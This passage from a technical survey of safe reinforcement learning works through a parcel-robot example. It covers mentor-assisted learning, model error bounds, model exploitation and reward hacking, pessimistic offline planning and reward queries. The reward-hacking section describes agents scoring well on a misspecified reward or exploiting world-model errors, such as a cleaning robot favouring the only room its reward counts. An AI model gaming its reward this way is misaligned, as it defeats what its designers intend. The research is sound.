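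But the theorem limits the number of failures, not the harm each one does. Suppose the person at the depot has only ever taken the road. The model then has no data about the bridge, so the robot's behaviour there depends on the value the designer chose for missing data. If that value is p = 0.5, the estimated value of a crossing is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the robot heads for the bridge. In ten trials, about eight robots would fall into the river, but under the theorem these losses would count as one failed policy. If the value is p = 0, the robot would match the expert at once and stop learning, even if the bridge had been repaired.

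A model can also be useful when its predictions are wrong, as long as it gives the right direction for adjustments. Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, evaluate each policy with real trials and use the model only to suggest small changes. Suppose a car finishes a turn 30 cm too far to the right. A model that predicted a perfect turn may still correctly predict that one more degree of steering moves the car 10 cm to the left, which suggests adding three degrees. Abbeel and colleagues report near-optimal performance in the real system from a crude model and a small number of real trials. The method suits tasks like steering, where a slightly wrong policy does slightly worse. It is less useful at the depot, where the choice is between the road and the bridge, with no intermediate option.

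### Why occasional questions are not enough

An agent that can ask before it acts might avoid even the first crash. Plaut and colleagues (2024) let the agent either choose an action or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, given that none has happened yet. Regret again compares the product of these payoffs over the whole run for the mentor and for the agent. The agent never sees a payoff, because in real life we see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

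The mentor's answers are only useful if they carry over to other situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalisation:

|μ(x, π_m(x)) − μ(x, π_m(x′))| ≤ L × the distance between x and x′,

where π_m is the mentor's policy. The left side is how much the chance of avoiding catastrophe in x changes if the agent uses the mentor's action for x′ instead. For example, if planks differ only in thickness and L is 0.001 per millimetre, following advice about a plank 5 mm thicker adds at most half a percentage point of risk.

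Even under this assumption, if the share of steps on which an algorithm asks the mentor for help tends to 0, its worst-case regret tends to 1. This means that on some problems the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

In the proof, this catastrophe results from many tiny risks. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The range from 0 to 1 is split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises from 0 at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is safe, so an answer in one section doesn't help in the others. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. This gives about 450,000 risky steps with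 an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A real mentor's choices usually follow some pattern. The positive result in the 2024 paper assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. One such class contains every rule of the form "cross if the planks are thicker than some limit", where the agent doesn't know the limit.

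The exact condition has two versions. The first requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The second requires a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every combination of choices, and also requires that no narrow range of situations comes up too often. The thickness rule meets only the second. Its VC dimension is 1, but an adversary could cause mistakes forever by presenting planks whose thickness falls between the thickest one the mentor has refused and the thinnest one the mentor has accepted.

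The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At random times it queries the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action. At each step it gets a proposed action from the list and queries the mentor unless the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation.

The weighted list limits how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how much risk each error can add. With L = 1 and a permitted distance of 0.01, a wrong action adds at most one percentage point of risk. Plaut and colleagues use a smaller permitted distance for longer planned runs, chosen so that both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question tend to 0 as the planned length grows. Within a single run, the total risk can't fall as time passes.

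### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

A robot can avoid the river by never leaving the depot, but then it delivers nothing. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with one attempt and irreversible actions could also earn a high reward while rarely asking for help. Plaut and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that it can. Their proof has three steps, each extending a guarantee from an easier problem to a harder one.

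1. They start with a standard learner that sees the correct answer after every step, and let it see answers only at randomly chosen steps. If it sees k answers in T steps on average, its regret is at most T/k times the bound for k steps with full feedback.
2. They add the similarity check, which turns any suitable learner of this kind into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. They run the same algorithm in an MDP. Its regret, compared with the mentor's total reward, is at most T + 1 times its regret in avoiding catastrophe. Because the latter tends to 0, so does the average loss of reward per step.

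An agent can earn less than its mentor because it reaches worse states, such as the river, or because it takes worse actions in the states it reaches. The third step, which is the surprising one, bounds the first loss. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee about catastrophe holds at the same time for every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probability of reaching particular states, which limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's.

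In an MDP, local generalisation has to hold for the dynamics. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a similar state, the next-state probabilities must be almost the same as under the mentor's action for the present state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually mean a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that treated those two sizes as close would be a bad one. Likewise, a rotten plank breaks the assumption unless the state description includes rot.

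The agent doesn't need to know L, but it has to measure exactly how close its present state is to the relevant earlier states where it asked for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of features n describing a state grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on the fraction of steps where the agent asks the expert a question and on the average regret per step both shrink like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps.

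| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 100 million |
| 2 | 10% | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten features, a mentor who spent ten seconds on each question would need about 1,500 hours to answer the questions from a million steps, so the burden of asking would soon matter as much as it did for the single question about the bridge. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent existing data at the start, which could make many of these questions unnecessary.

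### Agents with beliefs about their mentor

In two earlier methods, the agent decides when to ask for help by reasoning about what the mentor would do. In Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses that each describe the dynamics and the mentor's habits. At regular intervals, it picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best policy under it. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in this situation. If one does, the agent lets the mentor decide. It drops a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold.

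Suppose R = 4 and the bridge either always holds or always collapses, with equal probability. If it holds, the mentor crosses on one trip in ten, and if it collapses, the mentor never crosses. A robot that plans to cross will hand over to the mentor first. If the mentor crosses, the robot learns that the bridge is safe and uses it on every later trip. If the mentor takes the road 28 times in a row, the probability that the bridge is safe falls just below 5 per cent, and a robot with a 5 per cent threshold gives up on the bridge.

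On a safe bridge, this mentor earns an average of 1.3 per trip, while the robot ends up earning 4. Kosoy can therefore measure regret against the best possible policy. The proof requires that the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that it takes the best action with some minimum probability in every state. For an effective horizon of h steps, total regret grows like h^(3/4) and the number of handovers like h^(1/4). At 100 million steps, this means losing 1 per cent of the maximum reward and handing over about 100 times.

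Those figures leave out a factor that grows with the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, this factor is at least 1,000, so the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss unless the horizon is longer than about a trillion steps. The agent also has to know the horizon in advance.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many hypotheses, including ones where the next observation depends on everything that has happened so far. Their agent collects world models, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among these models. Planning from a fixed set of data can use similar pessimism.

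Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a bridge always holds and a 10 per cent chance that it collapses. A safe crossing is worth 1, and taking the road is worth 0.25. At β = 0.85, the robot considers only the possibility that the bridge holds, so it crosses. At β = 0.95, it also has to consider the possibility that the bridge collapses, which would make crossing worth almost nothing, so it takes the road.

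Pessimism alone could keep the robot on the road forever. To prevent this, the agent samples one world model and one mentor policy from its beliefs at every step, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor takes over. Suppose the robot thinks the mentor is equally likely to always cross or never cross, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The robot will then hand over on about 17 per cent of its first trips.

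Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the limit, the agent's value is at least the mentor's and the probability of handing over to the mentor tends to 0. Like the asymptotic guarantees in the previous section, the first guarantee compares the agent and the mentor from whatever situation the agent has reached. They also prove that, for any event in a broad class that has never happened before, there is a value of β at which the agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never be the first to cause it. The designer doesn't have to define the event for the agent.

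This result comes closer than any other here to protecting against dangers nobody has thought of, but it has gaps. The right β depends on the event, so the designer must choose a number without knowing which events it must cover. The protection also ends once the event has happened, so if the mentor falls into the river once, the robot is no longer protected from doing the same. The theorem applies to good events too. If nobody has ever delivered parcel B, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably leave the first delivery to the mentor. In general, nobody can compute the agent's beliefs in practice, which Cohen and Hutter accept in exchange for making so few assumptions.

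| Method | When the agent gets help | What it assumes about the helper | What its performance approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Before it starts | The demonstrations cover at least one good policy | The expert's return |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | At random, and when no similar question supports its action | A fixed policy from a known, learnable class | The mentor's total reward |
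| Kosoy | When a remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take the action | Never enters a trap, and sometimes acts optimally | The best possible reward |
| Cohen and Hutter | When the mentor might do much better than the agent's worst case | A policy that the agent considers possible | At least the mentor's value from the agent's present situation |

### Safe, available and well-informed mentors

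A guarantee that compares the agent with its mentor does not ensure that the agent will do better than the mentor. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one is about 37 per cent, and an agent with no regret may do no better. Plaut and colleagues accept this and say that if nobody can find a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

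Kosoy's agent is more vulnerable to a single mistake by the mentor, because it treats anything the mentor might do as safe. Suppose p = 0.2 and a distracted mentor wanders onto the bridge and happens to get across. The robot would discard every hypothesis under which the mentor never crosses. If the rest all describe a sound bridge, it would start crossing by itself, with an 80 per cent chance of falling each time.

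The models of asking for help also assume that the mentor answers before anything else happens. A robot at the depot can wait for an answer, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres while its backup driver takes two seconds to react. Plaut and colleagues mention backup drivers as a natural use of their approach, though they say that a mentor may not always be available. Asking about hypothetical situations in advance would remove the time pressure, but only for the situations someone had thought of.

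The mentor also has to understand the situation. In the two papers by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor's action depends only on the state that the agent observes. If the robot is carrying 100 kg and the mentor thinks it is carrying 10 kg, the advice will be right for the 10 kg load. Problems also arise when the mentor sees more than the robot. If the mentor can see rot and the robot can see only thickness, the mentor will accept one 30 mm plank and refuse another, and the robot will not be able to tell which answer applies to the next one.

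Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never stumble into a complicated disaster may still fail to recognise one when watching the agent. This favours methods where the mentor chooses the next action over those where the mentor has to spot the danger and step in. Letting the mentor choose doesn't help if the mentor is wrong about the dynamics. A mentor who wrongly believes that the bridge is 90 per cent safe will cross when asked, and a robot that does the same and falls into the river has no regret relative to the mentor.

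### Acting well without learning the reward

None of these methods infers a hidden reward from the mentor's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng assume that the agent knows the reward, and say that it could otherwise learn the reward from demonstrations by a method they published in 2004. But that method assumes known dynamics, which the 2005 algorithm is meant to learn, so running one after the other would not solve the problem when both the reward and the dynamics are unknown. Kosoy's hypotheses differ in their dynamics and in the mentor's behaviour, but they share a known reward function.

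Cohen and Hutter's agent learns about the reward because its world models predict rewards as well as observations. It could learn what parcel B is worth by seeing the reward after the mentor delivers the parcel. However, someone has to supply a numerical reward at every step, so the method doesn't apply where people can only show or say what they prefer.

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper sees only states and the mentor's actions, not the reward, so it would behave the same way whether R was 4 or 40. It therefore can't learn a false reward, which is an advantage when mistakes are irreversible. But like any robot that only copies the person, it can't work out for itself that a repaired bridge has become the better route, and has to rely on the mentor to notice the repair.

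## Planning with an approximate model of the dynamics

A robot with a world model and an estimate of the reward can work out whether a repaired bridge is a better route than the road without risking a crossing. But the world model will contain errors, and planning tends to favour actions that look better in the model than they really are.

### Model-predictive control

Value iteration works out the best action for every state in advance, which is impossible when a state is, say, a camera image. Many planners with learned world models therefore use model-predictive control, which plans only from the agent's present state:

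1. The agent uses its world model to predict where many different action sequences of a fixed length would lead.
2. It picks the sequence with the highest predicted reward.
3. It carries out the first action, or the first few, and discards the rest.
4. It observes where it really is and plans again.

The cross-entropy method is a common way to carry out the first two steps. The planner samples a few hundred random sequences, keeps the best tenth or so, samples new sequences that resemble those, and repeats.

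Replanning stops small errors from building up. If a car drifts 10 cm further each second than its model predicts, a ten-second plan will end a metre off course, but a car that replans every second is never more than about 10 cm from its predicted position. *HaM-World* (2026) points out that a planner that keeps replanning never needs accurate predictions 20 steps ahead. In its experiments on four simulated control tasks, planning 6 to 14 steps ahead worked best. Going from the usual 6 steps to 20 lowered the score by 9 to 86 per cent on three of the tasks, and planning took three to five times as long.

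Replanning only helps with errors that the agent survives. If a robot's model wrongly predicts that a bridge will hold its weight, the robot may be destroyed before it can replan.

### The simulation lemma

To prove that E3 works, Kearns and Singh had to show how accurate a model must be for planning. Researchers call their result the simulation lemma. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and its model puts at most a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states, whatever the state and action. (A robot that believes p = 0.9 when the truth is 0.2 has δ = 0.7 for the bridge.) The value that the model predicts for a policy then differs from the real value by at most

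γδ/(1−γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a smaller bound and show that it is the smallest possible:

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ)).

Both bounds come from following the probability that the model gets right. At each step, at least a fraction 1−δ of it stays right, so after t steps the model and reality still agree on at least (1−δ)ᵗ. On the rest, the predicted reward can be wrong by at most 1 per step. The total error is therefore at most

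Σ γᵗ × [1 − (1−δ)ᵗ],

which adds up to Lobel and Parr's bound. The original bound has tδ in place of the bracket, so it keeps adding new errors on paths that have already gone wrong. With δ = 0.01, tδ reaches 2 after 200 steps, which would mean that the model had misplaced twice as much probability as there is.

The table shows both bounds for a model that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step.

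| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The same one-step error thus affects 8 per cent of the largest possible value at a horizon of 10 and 91 per cent at a horizon of 1,000. In an example of the worst case, a robot earns 1 per step, and its model leaves out a 1 per cent chance per step that it breaks down permanently. At γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100, but the real value is about 50.

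Lobel and Parr show that a planner can lose up to twice the bound on the error in a single policy's estimated value, because its model may underestimate the value of the best policy and also overestimate the value of the one it picks.

### How planning picks out errors

The simulation lemma applies to all policies alike, but a planner chooses the policy with the highest value in its model, and that value may be high partly because of error. Suppose 100 bridges cross the river, all with p = 0.2, and the robot has watched ten carts try each one. Its estimates are right on average. Even so, there is a 96 per cent chance that, on at least one bridge, five or more of the ten carts got across by luck. The robot then estimates p at 0.5 or more for that bridge, predicts that crossing it is worth at least 2, and leaves the road. With the single bridge of the R-max example, the chance of such a mistake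 was only about one in three.

An agent with a wrong model of the dynamics can perform worse after it learns the true reward. The optimistic robot in the section on demonstrations stayed on the road because its errors about p and R cancelled. Suppose someone tells it that R = 4, while it still believes that p = 0.9. It predicts 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for the bridge against 1 for the road, so it crosses. It falls on four trips out of five, and the true value of a crossing is 0.8, which is less than the 1 it earned on the road when it had the wrong reward.

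Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search makes a plan worse. They studied world models that predict a compressed version of future camera images. The planner searches for actions whose predicted final image is close to an image of the goal. In the Wall task, where an agent has to get through a door into another room, they ran the cross-entropy method for up to 60 rounds and tested the plan from each round in the simulator. The share of plans that worked rose to 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. Over the usual 30 rounds, the model kept predicting that the plans were getting better.

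After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52 per cent of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved. This share was 14 to 68 per cent in seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and at most 8 per cent in the other six. Long searches are therefore often, but not always, harmful.

The failures were hard to detect from the predictions. Given one failing plan and one successful plan, the best of several warning scores picked out the failing one only 63 per cent of the time. Most of these scores measure how unfamiliar a prediction is, but the predicted final states of the failing plans looked ordinary.

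Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found that a world model can be good for comparing plans but bad for improving them. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, their baseline planner repeatedly adjusted its actions to reduce the predicted distance to a subgoal. The first 10 adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0, in the model's units. After 90 adjustments, the real distance was 23.4, and the gap between the real and predicted distances had grown from 8.6 to 16.7.

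Liu and colleagues then had the model choose among eight plans from each of three sources. A random choice would be the best of the eight 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Source of the plans | How often the model chose the best plan | Average overoptimism | Real distance after the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search in the model | 12% | 17.4 | 24.3 |
| Recorded behaviour from similar states | 27% | 1.9 | 30.1 |
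| A generator trained on recorded behaviour and given the goal | 22% | 1.2 | 23.0 |

The model's evaluations were useful for plans that resembled its training data, but no better than chance for plans that a planner had optimised using the model. Recorded plans still produced the worst results because few of them led towards the subgoal.

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested in simulated navigation whether planners that follow the model's gradients exploit its errors more than planners that sample, and found no evidence that they do. Every planner overestimated its return by about 2 when planning 10 steps ahead and about 2.5 at 30 steps. This only compares planners with each other, so all of them may have exploited the model to a similar degree. Some overestimation was expected anyway because of how the value estimate was trained.

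### When a model reverses the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation precisely. Two transition models are exploitable if one gives policy π a higher value than policy π′ and the other ranks them in the opposite order. Under the true dynamics, the road has value 1 and the bridge 0.8. In the optimistic robot's model, the road has value 1 and the bridge 3.6, so that model and the true dynamics are exploitable. A robot that believes p = 0.05 also has a wrong model, but its model ranks the road first, as the true dynamics do.

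The definition adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the specified or learned reward but badly on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. In its example, a family values the cleaning of each of three rooms at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. The robot therefore gets more reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although the family would prefer the latter.

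Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is almost unavoidable when the agent may choose any policy, including random ones. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same result for transition models, on any set of policies that contains an open subset. A set meets this condition if, for some policy in it, it also contains every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Examples are the set of all policies, the set of policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

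The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. For each policy, it compares the direction of change that raises the real value fastest with the direction that raises the model's predicted value fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions match throughout the open subset, the real and predicted values must rank all policies identically. The paper shows this using the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities.

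The new theorem needed its own proof because value is proportional to rewards but not to transition probabilities. Doubling the reward for a delivery doubles the value of making it, but if the route has two bridges in a row, doubling the chance of crossing each one multiplies the value by four. Probabilities also cannot be negative and must add up to 1, while rewards can be any numbers.

A wrong reward can cause any reversal that wrong dynamics can, but some reversals can only come from a wrong reward. For instance, a robot that knows p = 0.2 but believes R = 18 predicts 3.6 for the bridge, just as the optimistic robot does. But if the robot only has to choose which of two parcels to hand over at the depot, a wrong reward can reverse its choice, while a false belief about the bridge can't.

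The parallel also fails for finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for finite sets, every reward function has an unhackable substitute that ranks some policies differently and does not treat them all as equal. The 2026 paper corrects a small omission in this theorem and gives a counterexample to the same claim for transition models. But every transition model in the counterexample ranks the policies in the same order, so no error in the dynamics could mislead a planner. The choice between the road and the bridge shows the risk better, because the optimistic model reverses the ranking even though there are only two fixed policies.

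### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but the planner may choose neither policy in that pair. Suppose the robot makes two separate trips a day, each with a choice between a road and a bridge, and the designer replaces it after every fall. Crossing loses 0.2 on average compared with the road on the first trip and 0.4 on the second. The model has the first loss right but puts the second at 0.3. Consider two policies:

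- Crossing only on the second trip really loses 0.4, and the model predicts 0.3.
- Crossing always on the first trip and 40 per cent of the time on the second really loses 0.36, and the model predicts 0.32.

The model reverses the order of these policies, so it is exploitable. But it correctly predicts that taking the road on both trips is best, so a robot that plans with it still acts optimally.

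Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about rewards, saying that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversals involve policies that the agent would never find. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues that policy. The theorem also doesn't measure how much real value is lost through a reversal. If all the policies in a set come within 0.01 of the best real value, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.01.

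How often a planner chooses a badly overrated policy is therefore an empirical question. Tian and colleagues found that this can happen on most of the problems a planner had already solved or on none of them, depending on the model, the task and the planner.

### The safe horizon

A designer may not mind small reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways and each gives its preferred policy a lead of more than ε. Using Lobel and Parr's bound, the paper works out the longest effective horizon at which this cannot happen:

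H = [1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

Rewards again lie between 0 and 1. With a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/√δ steps. A model error of δ = 0.01 gives 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model 100 times as accurate.

A tolerance of 1 is stricter over more steps, because it is 9 per cent of the largest possible value at 11 steps but only 1 per cent at 101 steps. If the designer instead accepts reversals of up to 10 per cent of the largest possible value, the same bound allows about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,100 for an error of 0.0001.

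The formula describes the worst case, in which one action is harmless, another has a chance δ of ending all rewards, and the model confuses the two. Most errors do less damage. In the paper's two examples of exploitable models, with an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52.

In practice, δ is hard to find. It has to cover every state and action, including those that the agent has no data about.

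### Planning less far ahead

The simplest defence against model error is to plan over a shorter horizon than the task's. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that this can produce a better policy when the agent has estimated its model from data. They explain that planning over a longer horizon can overfit the estimated model. More policies can be optimal in some model when the horizon is longer, so the planner has more chances to choose one because of an estimation error.

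With an exact model, a shorter horizon can only make the plan worse. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and the dynamics that limit this loss. The horizon can also vary by state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and plans less far ahead where they build up fastest.

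But a short horizon can be dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose an irreplaceable robot has 100 trips to make, and its model has p = 0.9 when the true value is 0.2. If it plans one trip ahead, it starts crossing at once and earns 1 on average before it falls. If it plans all 100 trips in the same wrong model, it predicts that a 10 per cent risk of falling would lose it too many later deliveries. It therefore takes the road for the first 87 trips, starts crossing only when 13 remain, and earns about 88 on average. The longer plan earns more, even though its predictions are less reliable, because it takes into account what the robot would lose by falling.

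### Penalties and worst cases

Another defence is to keep the planner away from situations that the model's training data barely covers. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that shows why this helps. Its bound has one term for the model's average error on the data and another for how far the new policy departs from the policy that collected the data. Even a small departure can make the bound useless. If the old policy chose two actions equally often and the new one chooses them 57 and 43 per cent of the time, the second term is about 25 at γ = 0.9, although no policy can have a value above 10.

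Two methods from 2020 made this defence popular for agents that learn from a fixed log. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues train several models on the same data, use them to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and subtract λ times this uncertainty from the reward before planning. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues add an absorbing state, which has a very low reward and which the agent can never leave. They plan as if the agent will end up there wherever the models' predictions differ too much.

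Suppose five models put p at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Their predictions of a crossing's value average 2, with a standard deviation of 1.13. If the robot subtracts the whole standard deviation from the average, it values a crossing at 0.87 and takes the road. If it subtracts half, it values a crossing at 1.43 and heads for the bridge. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that the choice of how pessimistic to be expresses how much the agent trusts its model, and so is more than a technical detail.

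If all five models estimated p at 0.9, the robot would subtract nothing for disagreement. This can happen when the models share a design or a flaw in their data. On the Wall task, for example, the failing plans exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images.

A robust MDP replaces the single model with a set of possible dynamics, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent works similarly. If the set allows any p from 0.1 to 0.9, the worst-case value of crossing is 0.4 and the robot takes the road. If the designer is too confident and allows only 0.3 to 0.9, the worst-case value is 1.2 and the robot crosses. The worst-case guarantee holds only if the set contains the true dynamics. A very wide set is more likely to contain them but makes the agent overly cautious. With the range from 0.1 to 0.9, the robot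 would still take the road after a repair that raised p to 0.9, and would earn 2.6 less per trip than by crossing.

Two methods from 2026 check the plan itself. Tian and colleagues train a small network to infer which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next, and they penalise plans whose actions don't match. Their world models predict only every fifth state, so the network recovers the sum of five actions. This check raised success on the Wall task from 39 to 76 per cent without retraining the world model, and added at most about 3 per cent to the planning time. It also raised success on a robot-arm task from 70 to 81 per cent for an agent that replanned as it went, so replanning alone had not removed the problem.

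Liu and colleagues generate plans that resemble recorded behaviour and use the world model mainly to choose among them. Choosing the best of 100 plans gave a real distance of 20.2, better than the search achieved at any length they tested. They can also improve the plans with a few adjustments, but penalise any move away from the original.

Neither method would necessarily protect the parcel robot. The prediction that stepping onto the bridge leads to the far bank is consistent, so it would pass the check that Tian and colleagues use, even if it comes true only one time in five. If the recorded behaviour includes a few lucky crossings, the generator may generate another.

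### Models trained for decisions

A model is usually trained to maximize the probability of the transitions in its data, so a mistake about a rare event has little effect on its training score, however much harm it could do. Suppose a log contains 990 trips by road and 10 attempts to cross the bridge, two of them successful. Predicting a success probability of p = 0.9 instead of 0.2 for the bridge lowers the average log-probability by only 0.014 per trip. A model with limited capacity could gain more by predicting traffic on the road slightly better.

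Researchers call this problem objective mismatch. A survey by Wei and colleagues traces the term to a 2020 paper by Lambert and others, which found that more accurate models often did not lead to higher returns. The survey covers 46 papers that try to reconcile the goals of model accuracy and high returns. The most common approach is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues described in 2020. A value-equivalent model may predict the wrong next states, as long as the planner's value calculations still come out right. MuZero, a program that plays board games and video games, learns its model on a similar principle.

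A value-equivalent model saves effort by leaving out details that don't affect the reward, which is a drawback when the reward is unknown. Suppose a failed crossing can leave the robot either in the river or in the mud beside it. If only deliveries count, both outcomes are worth 0, and the model can treat them as the same. If the family later says that it wants its robots back, such a model can't be used to predict which crossings end in the mud, where someone could rescue the robot. An agent that is still learning the reward needs a model that keeps such distinctions, even if that makes it larger and less accurate on average.

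### Inferring the reward from fixed data

These defences all assume that the agent knows the reward or observes it in the data. In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the agent must infer the reward from a fixed set of demonstrations, and it cannot collect new data to correct its model. The same model error can then distort both the inferred reward and the policy. For example, the inferred reward may be high in a state that the expert never visited, while the model wrongly predicts that the agent can reach it.

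Two methods from 2023 apply pessimism to this problem. *CLARE*, by Yue, Wang and colleagues, combines expert demonstrations with a larger set of lower-quality behaviour. It raises the inferred reward for behaviour found in the data and lowers it for behaviour that the agent produces only in its world model. This discourages the agent from going where there is no data to support either the reward or the model. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, by Zeng, Li and colleagues, estimates the reward that makes the expert's choices most probable, assuming that the expert also avoids anything for which the learned model's predictions are uncertain. Both groups report better results than earlier offline methods on simulated walking and running robots.

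A simplified version of the second method shows how the penalty changes the inference. Suppose the robot estimates p = 0.9 from very little data, so it subtracts 3 from the value of a crossing. The person takes the road, which implies that 0.9R − 3 is at most 1, so R is at most 4.44. Without the penalty, the robot would infer that R is at most 1.11, which excludes the true value of 4.

This caution helps once engineers have repaired the bridge and reliable data show that it always holds. If every value from 0 to 4.44 is equally likely, the robot's average estimate is 2.22, so it can drop the penalty, compare 2.22 with 1 and start to cross. The optimistic robot, with its estimate of 0.56, would still take the road.

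The assumption about the expert can also cause errors. Suppose R = 2 and the bridge is 90 per cent safe. A person who knows this will cross, because a crossing is worth 1.8. A robot that subtracts a penalty of 3 and assumes the person does the same will conclude that R is at least 4.44. The error shrinks as the person keeps crossing, because each crossing adds data, which reduces the penalty.

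## Asking people to judge imagined behaviour

A robot that can ask questions can show a person a simulated delivery of parcel B and ask how good that would be, so it doesn't have to infer R from fixed demonstrations. The person's judgement of a finished trip doesn't depend on p, so it is useful even if the robot's model of the bridge is wrong.

Reddy and colleagues built their method on this idea. They call it ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization".

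### How ReQueST works

1. The method trains a generative model on trajectories that it collects without a person's help. This combines a world model with a model of the states in which episodes begin, so it can estimate how probable any trajectory is.
2. It synthesises new trajectories, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
3. It trains several neural networks to predict these labels. Together, this ensemble forms the reward model.
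4. It returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the reward model's predictions.
5. It deploys an agent that plans by model-predictive control, using the world model to predict states and the reward model to score them.

In the experiments, a small set of labelled demonstrations got the reward model started. These didn't have to be good demonstrations.

The person labels each step, and the designer sets how much risk is acceptable by giving each label a fixed reward. In a navigation test, good was worth 1, neutral 0 and unsafe −10. A step with an 80 per cent chance of being good and a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe therefore scored 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so the agent would avoid it. In a driving test, good was worth 10 and unsafe −1, so the same step would have scored 7.8.

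These three labels are too coarse for the parcel robot. Delivering either parcel would get the label "good", so the robot would never learn that B is worth four times as much as A. Reddy and colleagues say people could also give comparisons, or the reward model could predict a number directly.

To decide what to show the person, ReQueST looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

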